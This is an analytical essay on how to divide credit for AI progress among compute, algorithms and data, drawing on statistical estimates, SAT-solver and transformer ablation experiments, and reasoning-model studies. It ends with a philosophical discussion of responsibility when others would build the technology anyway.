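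Yet the same study estimates that shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 in less than two years. This progress explains little of the variation because models from the same period all benefited from it.

### Easy and hard targets

Another way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and track how much compute is needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 with AlexNet's accuracy as the target and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the result depends strongly on the target.

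| Target accuracy on ImageNet | Halving time (months) | Implied yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | About 250,000-fold |

The halving time varies more than tenfold, and the last row is absurd as a general rate of progress. Such a figure can arise if an old design improves with more compute but levels off at, say, 85% accuracy. A laboratory aiming for 60% can get there with the old design by buying more chips, so better algorithms save money but aren't necessary. If the target is 88%, no amount of compute is enough for the old design, so better algorithms pass the but-for test however small the improvement in accuracy.

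Mertens and colleagues' results show the same effect within one dataset. They used their equation to explain changes in the best model available and in the smallest model that could score at least 15% after a correction for guessing. The table gives each factor's contribution in log-odds.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30% to 85% | 17% to 18% |
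| Training compute | About 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute growth was more than enough to explain the whole improvement. For the easy target, compute fell, and better methods made up the difference. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, but scaling still dominated at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues left out models with such estimates. "Compute drove progress" is therefore a fair description of how the best models improved, but it poorly describes how modest abilities came to need less compute.

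Fitting one equation to models at every performance level avoids choosing a target. Ho, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, describes this as in effect averaging over thresholds, but says it requires plenty of data and assumes a particular scaling law. The equation also assumes that a year of progress is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale.

If that assumption is wrong, the estimate depends on the direction of the comparison. We could ask how much more compute 2020 algorithms would need to match a 2024 system, or how much less compute 2024 algorithms would need to match a 2020 system. The first question compares the algorithms at larger amounts of compute than the second, so it gives a bigger number when a new algorithm helps more at large scale.

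### Inputs that rose together

Later models tended to have more parameters, more text and better algorithms all at once, so equations that divide the credit differently can fit the data almost equally well. Ho and colleagues' estimates show signs of this problem. Neither α<sub>year</sub> nor β<sub>year</sub> is statistically distinguishable from zero, and resampling that raises one tends to lower the other. Only their combined effect is reasonably stable, so the study is a better guide to the overall rate of progress than to whether algorithms saved parameters or data.

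The time trend may also include an interaction between algorithms and scale. If some algorithms work better at larger scale, part of their benefit appears only as compute grows, but is counted in the equation as an effect of time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that growth in compute, rather than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most of the measured trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. They add that this estimate may be too low if the transformer also made it worthwhile to use much more compute.

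The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at a given date. Whitfill (2025) doubts this in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, and argues that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on the quality of their algorithms. If so, the estimates will be biased, and may be too high or too low.

If the laboratories with the best algorithms also collect the most data, models with large datasets have low losses partly because of their algorithms, but the equation attributes the whole effect to data. The estimate of β<sub>data</sub> is then too high, and the estimate of algorithmic progress, which depends on β<sub>year</sub> divided by β<sub>data</sub>, is too low. If laboratories with worse algorithms instead collect more data to compensate, their algorithms offset some of the benefit of the extra data,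 so the estimate of β<sub>data</sub> is too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample, and set the true rate of algorithmic progress at 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between the amount of data and the quality of algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much laboratories differ, but they show that the bias could be large.

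Some evidence suggests that the real bias makes algorithms look too important. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, β<sub>data</sub> is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, their estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. The 22,000-fold gain would shrink to its ninth root, about threefold, and the share for algorithms would fall from 42% to about 7%. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure very much a first pass, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to their sample, which covers a different range of scales.

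In a later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to measure the effect of compute separately. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, then compared large and small models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama to see how much extra compute raised the score when algorithms and data stayed the same. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to software.

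The study's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year. The three generations of models gave separate estimates of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. With only four models in each generation, the value of compute is uncertain, and a small error in it changes the result a lot. The study also had too little data to test whether software gains depend on scale, so it assumed that they don't.

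### Better data counted as better algorithms

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that when a model needs less text, their equation can't separate the effect of a better algorithm from the effect of better text. Beren Millidge, who thinks most of the credit belongs to data, compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have nearly the same design and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and contained vast numbers of artificially generated mathematics and programming problems, along with multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages.

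Much of this data was better in the sense that it resembled the tests. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, where nobody measures performance. If so, part of the measured efficiency gain applies only to what benchmarks cover, and measuring a different outcome would show a smaller gain. Millidge proposes checking this directly by training an older and a newer design on both an older and a newer dataset with the same compute, but had no results to report.

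Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, accepts much of this argument in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should have been about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent innovations both played an important part, but isn't sure that either can account for a gain that large.

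Some of the apparent gain from software comes from compute used to train another model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. According to the review, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but the 3% leaves out the compute that trained BERT. That compute was also necessary for the result, but the usual accounting credits its contribution to software.

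The estimated rate is much lower when data is held fixed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithms alone improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size stay the same.

### How wide the current range is

Estimates of the yearly improvement now differ by more than a factor of ten. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less compute than any model before them. Its estimate includes gains from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

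| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image networks | 2.5-fold | 1.4- to 10-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models before post-training | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
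| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier capabilities | – | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI's review, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |

The range for the 2024 study comes from the Epoch AI review, which recalculated it with updated data, and is much wider than the original. The review's own figures are a best guess and an 80% interval, which Ho chose by judgment after looking at the other estimates and says might change from day to day. Still, nearly all the methods suggest a several-fold improvement each year, and Ho takes this as evidence that progress is fast even though no single estimate is reliable.

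Estimates of software progress are too uncertain to show whether compute or software has contributed more in recent years, even when everyone agrees on the outcome and the scale. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute grows about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, software would account for 30% of the growth in effective compute if it improves twofold a year, 59% if it improves tenfold, and 71% if it improves fiftyfold.

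*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers have published little about their training compute since 2024, so newer models may not help much. More models wouldn't remove the selection bias either, because laboratories would still choose their compute with their algorithms in mind. Whitfill suggests looking for cases where something unrelated to a laboratory's algorithms changed how much compute it had, or running experiments that set the compute or the algorithm directly.

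## Experiments that swap or remove one factor

An experiment can test combinations of factors that never occurred historically. For example, researchers can install a program from 2019 on a 1999 computer and see how well it works. This avoids the main weakness of the statistical estimates, which is that algorithms, data and compute mostly improved together, so their effects are hard to separate.

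### Old and new software on old and new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran such an experiment on SAT problems. A SAT problem asks whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. They ran three programs from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best program in each group solved.

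| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 73 | 93 |
| New software | 106 | 195 |

New hardware alone added 20 problems and new software alone added 33, but the two together added 122. The remaining 69, more than half of the improvement, came from their interaction.

Hardware's contribution therefore depends on when we add it. It adds 20 problems (16% of the total improvement) if it comes first and 89 (73%) if the new software is already there. Software adds 33 if it comes first and 102 if it comes second. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 45% of the credit to hardware and 55% to software, but neither factor adds that share in either order.

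The but-for test gives a different answer for each target. If the target is 90 solved problems, either new software or new hardware would have been enough alone, so success with both is overdetermined. If the target is 150, both were necessary. If it is 100, new software is enough alone but new hardware isn't, so software gets all the credit.

Fichte and colleagues concluded that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware. That conclusion rests on a small lead for algorithms, 106 to 93, which disappears under another reasonable way of scoring. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three programs from a period solved it, the old programs on the new computer and the new programs on the old computer each solve 124 problems. The old programs solve 87 on the old computer, and the new programs solve 198 on the new one.

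The best program also changes from cell to cell. A program called Grasp solved the 73 problems, and one called siege solved the 93. Grasp gained only 3 problems from the new computer, whereas siege gained 56. The 20 problems credited to hardware are therefore the difference between the best old program on each computer, not the gain of any particular program.

MapleSat19 solved 195 problems on the 2019 computer, more than any other program, but only 77 on the 1999 one. Fichte and colleagues suspect this was partly because it was heavily tuned for modern hardware. If so, the experiment may understate what software could have done without better computers, since programmers would have spent those 20 years writing for 1999 hardware.

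Some of the variation between programs comes from how well people wrote them rather than from the method. The computer scientist Donald Knuth reduced this problem by writing his own versions of several generations of SAT method in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks. With a step that simplifies each problem beforehand, his version of the early-1990s method solved 4 problems on the old computer and 45 on the new one. His version of the method that replaced it in the late 1990s solved 31 on the old computer and 104 on the new one. New hardware alone therefore added 41 problems, more than the 27 added by the new method alone. Without the simplifying step, the older method solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so faster hardware didn't help.

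The choice of problems also affects the result. Fichte and colleagues wanted problems that were hard for new programs but not hopeless for old ones. They rejected one older collection because a modern program on modern hardware solved almost every problem in it within a second. They also avoided recent competition problems that were too large for the 1999 computer, because these would have required new hardware whatever the software. They left out programs that do many calculations in parallel, which would have favoured the new computer. These choices make the comparison fair, but the problems aren't a representative sample of what people have used SAT programs for since 1999.

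### Removing the parts of a language model

A language model has many more parts to swap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retuned the training, and measured how many times as much compute the network needed to reach the same loss. That ratio is the component's compute-equivalent gain.

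| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each attention step, instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters, instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67-fold |
| "Rotary" signals that tell the network where each word is | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09-fold |
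| A newer schedule for the size of training steps | Under 1.05-fold |

Researchers usually combine separate gains by multiplying them. Without AdamW, the gains multiply to 3.55. But when Gundlach and colleagues undid all these changes at once, leaving a 2017-style design that still used AdamW, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute. When the earlier switch from the LSTM to the transformer is included, multiplying predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

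They explain the difference with a car. A Model T engine would probably work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. If we test every old part this way and combine the losses, we exaggerate how much better the modern car is. An ablation is a but-for test, so its results overlap for the same reason that the three factors in the thousandfold row received 300% of the credit. Adding each new component to the 2017 design would probably have given smaller gains, just as new hardware improved SAT solving more when the software was already new.

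But the size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to networks of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compare individual training runs instead, undoing the changes together removes a 2.7-fold gain. Most of the single-component gains also came from individual runs, so 2.7 may be the fairer number to compare with 3.55, which would mean the components overlap only modestly.

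### An advantage that grows with compute

All of these gains are small compared with the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues added generous estimates from other studies for better data and designs that they didn't test, but their total for small networks was still only 75.8-fold. They therefore tested whether some innovations help more at larger scale.

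They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family. If *C* is training compute in FLOP and "excess loss" is the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9, the curves are

transformer's excess loss = 86.2 × *C*<sup>−0.093</sup>

LSTM's excess loss = 39.7 × *C*<sup>−0.067</sup>

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute the LSTM would need to match the transformer. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, is proportional to *C*<sup>0.39</sup> because 0.093/0.067 is about 1.39. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies this advantage by about 2.4. A 2017-style transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the later components seem to help by about the same factor at every size.

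Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023.

| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two innovations are scale-dependent and together account for 88% of the total. The second is DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla work, which corrected earlier advice that had led to models too large for the amount of text they learned from. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect from DeepMind's published scaling law and did not train any models to test it. The 2.6-fold gain includes a twofold gain, estimated from other people's studies, for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for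 each piece of text.

If this is right, whether algorithms improved faster than hardware depends on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have brought a total gain of only 20-fold at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, less than the 32-fold that a decade of Moore's law would bring. The gain was far larger at the 2023 frontier. The three-factor example assumed that the gain from algorithms would stay the same if compute went back to its old level. For the most important algorithm of the period, that assumption is apparently wrong by a factor of hundreds.

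But nobody trained an LSTM with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The largest experimental runs used around 10<sup>17</sup>, so the estimate extends the curves across about five powers of ten, and a small error in the exponents changes the result greatly over that distance. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations supply most of the gain throughout that range, so there is better evidence that they were important than there is for how large their effect was.

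The curves fit the measured points closely, so the more serious worry is that the LSTMs were at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might close some of the gap. Their own ablations include a precedent. Researchers long thought that SGD was much worse than Adam for transformers, until somebody found settings that made it nearly as good. Earlier evidence on exponents is mixed. A study of speech models also found that transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs did, but a study of translation found little difference.

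The networks also read only 128 tokens at a time, or roughly 100 words. Some innovations were meant for much longer passages. The rotary signals are one example, so their measured gain may understate how much they help models that read whole books.

### One series of models and two rates of progress

Scale-dependent innovations make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving, because the rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design but use more compute each year. The algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, over which the mixture-of-experts design gives the same twofold gain every year.

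Both calculations are correct. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 2.4 with every tenfold rise in compute, so if compute grows tenfold every two years, the advantage grows by more than 50% a year even with no new inventions. This growth comes from the interaction between the transformer and compute, and the choice of baseline determines whether it is credited to algorithms (with LSTMs) or to compute (with transformers).

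*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay on these results, illustrates the same point with round numbers. Suppose everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a study that compares everything with LSTMs will report a further tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, even though no algorithm changed. The essay objects to calling this algorithmic progress, which is reasonable if the aim is to count new ideas. But the extra compute would have achieved much less with LSTMs, so the improvement can't be credited to compute alone either.

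Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the problem shrinks when a company compares each model with its own previous one. In his invented example, a company uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2026, along with better algorithms. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the new model, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests the new algorithms at the 2025 level of compute, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match them, so the new algorithms look 2.5 times as efficient.

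Effective compute improves tenfold whether compute or algorithms change first. If compute grows first, it contributes a factor of 3 and algorithms a factor of 3.3. If algorithms improve first, they contribute a factor of 2.5 and compute a factor of 4. The two splits are fairly close because compute only tripled between the measurements. They could differ enormously over a decade in which compute grew a million-fold.

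### Separating model design from data

Gundlach and colleagues could not test datasets, because a model's loss depends on which text it has to predict. A model trained on encyclopedias will predict an encyclopedia's text better than a model trained on web forums will. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. This is close to the test that *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* had proposed.

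The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger part of the web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data increased compute efficiency 12.0-fold and better recipes increased it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large (12.0 divided by 3.7). On the logarithmic scale people normally use to divide effective compute, the gain from data is about 1.9 times as large, and its share would be 66%.

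That share is correct only if the two gains multiply, and they don't seem to. Together, the improvements in recipes and data raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is about a third of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

What this means depends on the baseline. If Patel and Han tested the new data with the 2019 recipe, and the new recipe with the 2019 data, then the two improvements partly overlap, and a developer who already has one gains less from the other. If they started from the 2025 combination and removed one improvement at a time, then each improvement is worth more when the other is present, like the parts of the modern car. Overlap seems more likely, since they report benchmark scores relative to the 2019 combination, but they don't say which recipe or dataset they held fixed when measuring the two separate gains.

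The range of possible shares is the same on either reading. If data contributes a 12-fold gain in one order, recipes contribute the remaining 1.25-fold of the joint gain. In the other order, recipes contribute 3.7-fold and data about 4.1-fold.

| | Data's gain | Recipes' gain | Data's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which data adds 12.0-fold | 12.0-fold | 1.25-fold | 92% |
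| Order in which recipes add 3.7-fold | 4.1-fold | 3.7-fold | 52% |

The average is 72%, and data gets at least half the credit in both orders. This calculation assumes that the gains don't depend on scale and that all three estimates are accurate. Benchmark scores for small models are noisy, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

Patel and Han describe the two improvements as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That figure is not strong evidence against a large interaction. The same calculation for the four SAT results above gives 86%, even though new hardware added 20 problems in one case and 89 in the other. A simple sum can explain most of the variation in a table and still be badly wrong about one combination, and the combination where everything is new is usually the one we want to explain. Some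 of the 12% that Patel and Han's sum leaves unexplained may also be noise in the benchmark scores.

Patel and Han doubt that the split would be the same for the largest models. Careful selection of training text matters a lot for a small model because it can't absorb much. A large model has room for mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to read the same pages dozens of times. Many changes in model design were meant to stop large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Patel and Han compare the models of 2019 to small sailboats and later ones to container ships, which may be no faster but can carry far more. In a run too large for the 2019 recipe to complete, the newer recipe would pass the but-for test however little compute it saved in small runs.

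An informal estimate for a slightly larger project also points to data as the largest factor. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. These are guesses that multiply to 600, as many other sets of numbers would. Since the nanochat code is public, somebody could test them by training the model on GPT-2's kind of data.

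How much data matters depends on what is measured. Meta's Llama 3 is unusually easy to extend so that it can read longer documents, but because Meta kept the training data secret, nobody could tell whether the data or the design was responsible. Researchers at Ai2, a non-profit institute, compared design choices from three families of models while holding data and training methods fixed. They found that design was a primary cause of the differences in how well models handled long documents. An average score on ten benchmarks of short questions would not have revealed this.

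These experiments also don't cover the most recent progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that a closely related measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The newest recipes and datasets that Patel and Han tested date from 2025, so we can't use their results to determine whether data, design or compute caused the acceleration.

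### Reasoning training and longer answers

The gains of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 come from both reinforcement learning and longer outputs, which use more compute on every question. Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to divide the gain between the two in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which Epoch AI published in August 2025.

A curve fitted to the training compute and benchmark scores of earlier models gives an estimate of how much training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. On a test of PhD-level science questions, matching o1 would have taken about nine times as much as its probable predecessor, GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, the figure was around ten times as much, although individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times.

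Ho and Berg separated the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer outputs using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets users turn extended thinking on or off. They assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They estimated the effect of the training by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and the effect of longer outputs by then turning thinking on. The two contributions were roughly equal on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would be the product of two gains of about 3.2-fold each.

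Turning off extended thinking doesn't isolate the effect of training very well, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet still writes two to three times as much as its predecessor. Part of the gain credited to training may therefore come from longer answers. Turning extended thinking on makes the output another 10 to 20 times longer.

Another problem works in the other direction, because this experiment lacks one of the four cells that a complete experiment, like the SAT one, would have. The missing cell is a model with no reasoning training that writes very long answers. If such a model gained nothing from the extra length, longer outputs would give a 3.2-fold gain after the training and no gain before it. Training would give a 3.2-fold gain if it came first and the full tenfold gain if it came last. Averaging the two orders would give training three-quarters of the credit instead of half. Researchers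 with access to the original model could estimate the missing cell by prompting it to reason at length.

The gain also depends on the task. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked. Reasoning helped greatly with competition mathematics but hardly at all with guessing where someone took a photograph. One likely reason is that developers can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them.

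More recent comparisons hold the quality of the underlying model fixed but don't separate the effects of post-training and output length. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss before post-training, yet scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted a trend to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose underlying networks predicted text equally well, scores on the same kind of index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall.

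The ratio is 52% (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%), so something other than better text prediction may account for about half of the recent progress in open models. But this is another statistical estimate from models that developers chose to build, so selection could bias it, for example if companies with better underlying networks also invest more in reasoning training.

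## Responsibility when someone else would have done it

When several causes were each enough for an advance, the people behind any one of them can truthfully say that it would have happened without them. If the advance does harm, they may use this to argue that the harm is not their responsibility. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology would have arrived without us.
2. People are responsible only for the difference they make.
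3. Therefore we are not responsible for the technology's arrival.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Whether the technology would have arrived anyway is a question of fact, and the answer is often "probably, but later or in a different form". The claim that people are responsible only for the difference they make is a moral one, and it implies that if two people each fatally shoot the same person at the same moment, neither is responsible for the death.

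### How an AI developer uses the argument

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. He did so partly to provoke a public debate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor.

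Amodei uses the claim about rivals to argue that stopping would achieve little. Some of Anthropic's critics take this kind of reasoning as a denial of responsibility, but he doesn't go that far. His argument leaves open who would be to blame if something went wrong, and he wants companies to take precautions voluntarily and governments to regulate them. Critics object to this narrower argument too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing" and rules out doing very much else, on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

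### Would others really have done the same?

"Nearly as fast" still means later, so a company that builds a system first is responsible at least for its earlier arrival. Amodei himself values time highly. He wants to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips because he thinks this could delay them for a few years and let democracies use the gap to build AI more carefully. If a few years are worth that much, a few months are probably worth something too. Amodei could reply that a delay at an American company would use up the lead over authoritarian countries, but that argument is about which delays are useful and doesn't justify ignoring them.

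Rivals may also build something different. If they are less careful, a careful company may have a good reason to build the technology itself, depending on how the rivals respond. Suppose the careful company's system would have a 2% chance of causing a major accident, its rival's system would have a 5% chance, and these risks are independent.

| What happens | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
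| Only the rival launches | 5% |
| The careful company launches and the rival stays out | 2% |
| Both launch as planned | 6.9% |
| Both launch, but the rival cuts its testing to keep up, which raises its own risk to 8% | 9.8% |

In this example, the careful company makes the world safer only if it displaces the rival or makes the rival more careful. If the rival would have launched in the same way whatever the careful company did, the careful company's launch adds to the danger.

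Some evidence suggests that AI companies respond to each other. GPT-3 gave DeepMind an "organizational push" towards larger language models, and OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours about Anthropic's success with a related one. We therefore can't treat rivals' plans as fixed, and a company that says others are racing may be one of the reasons they are racing. But neither case shows that a rival became less careful.

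It becomes a serious problem if every developer reasons that someone else would build the technology anyway. Three companies might all prefer to stop, but each carries on because it expects the other two to continue. Each is right that stopping alone would change little, but only because the other two are carrying on for the same reason. The technology is not inevitable, because all three would stop if they trusted each other to do so.

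Amodei answers that nobody has a way to enforce an agreement with authoritarian countries, which have too much to gain from AI to stop voluntarily. He may be right, but the premise then depends on whether governments could monitor and enforce a limit, which companies and governments can influence. Amodei thinks a shared legal framework could manage the race between companies within democracies, so he doesn't regard their behaviour towards each other as beyond anyone's control.

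### Harm that no single refusal would have prevented

Even when refusing to do something would change nothing, that may not excuse doing it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* examines this excuse. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else will do it otherwise. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since somebody will always take those jobs.

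People often confuse this excuse with the excuse that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers the second excuse with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. Each lunch has 100 beans, and nobody would notice losing one. The villagers go just as hungry as before, although no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them.

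Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it rather than none. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It doesn't settle whether each act is wrong, because a real but tiny share of a harm may not be enough to condemn what someone did. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of lecture notes on the paper, records the objection that everyone in Los Angeles contributes only a little to its polluted air.

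A bandit who refuses to take the beans leaves the villagers with slightly more to eat, but if the scientist refuses the job, the research goes on. So the bandit example doesn't refute the scientist's argument either. Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. Glover cites David Lyons's argument that we would have to describe the act fully, as taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position took the job, there would be no more weapons research than if someone else had done it.

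Glover's reply to the scientist is to look for effects that the excuse leaves out:

- The scientist could look for more useful research instead, which the other applicants might not have done.
- A refusal on principle may make weapons work slightly less respectable among scientists, whereas a disappointed applicant would probably just complain about the job market.
- Someone who takes the job can't campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.
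- Working in bad faith every day may damage the scientist's honesty and self-respect elsewhere.

Such effects can also build on themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. A party that loses votes looks less likely to win, so it loses more votes at the next election. Similarly, one laboratory's refusal could make it easier for the next to refuse, or one laboratory's entry could convince the others that they have to hurry.

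Glover admits that this reply doesn't always work. A scientist with no influence, a large family to support and no other job prospects might do no good by refusing. In such cases we must either accept the excuse or stop judging each act only by its own effects.

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit considers a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit accepts that neither act, considered separately, made the man worse off. But he argues that an act can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who together harm the man are the smallest group such that, if all of them had acted differently, he would not have been harmed. Here that group is the two shooters, not any bystanders.

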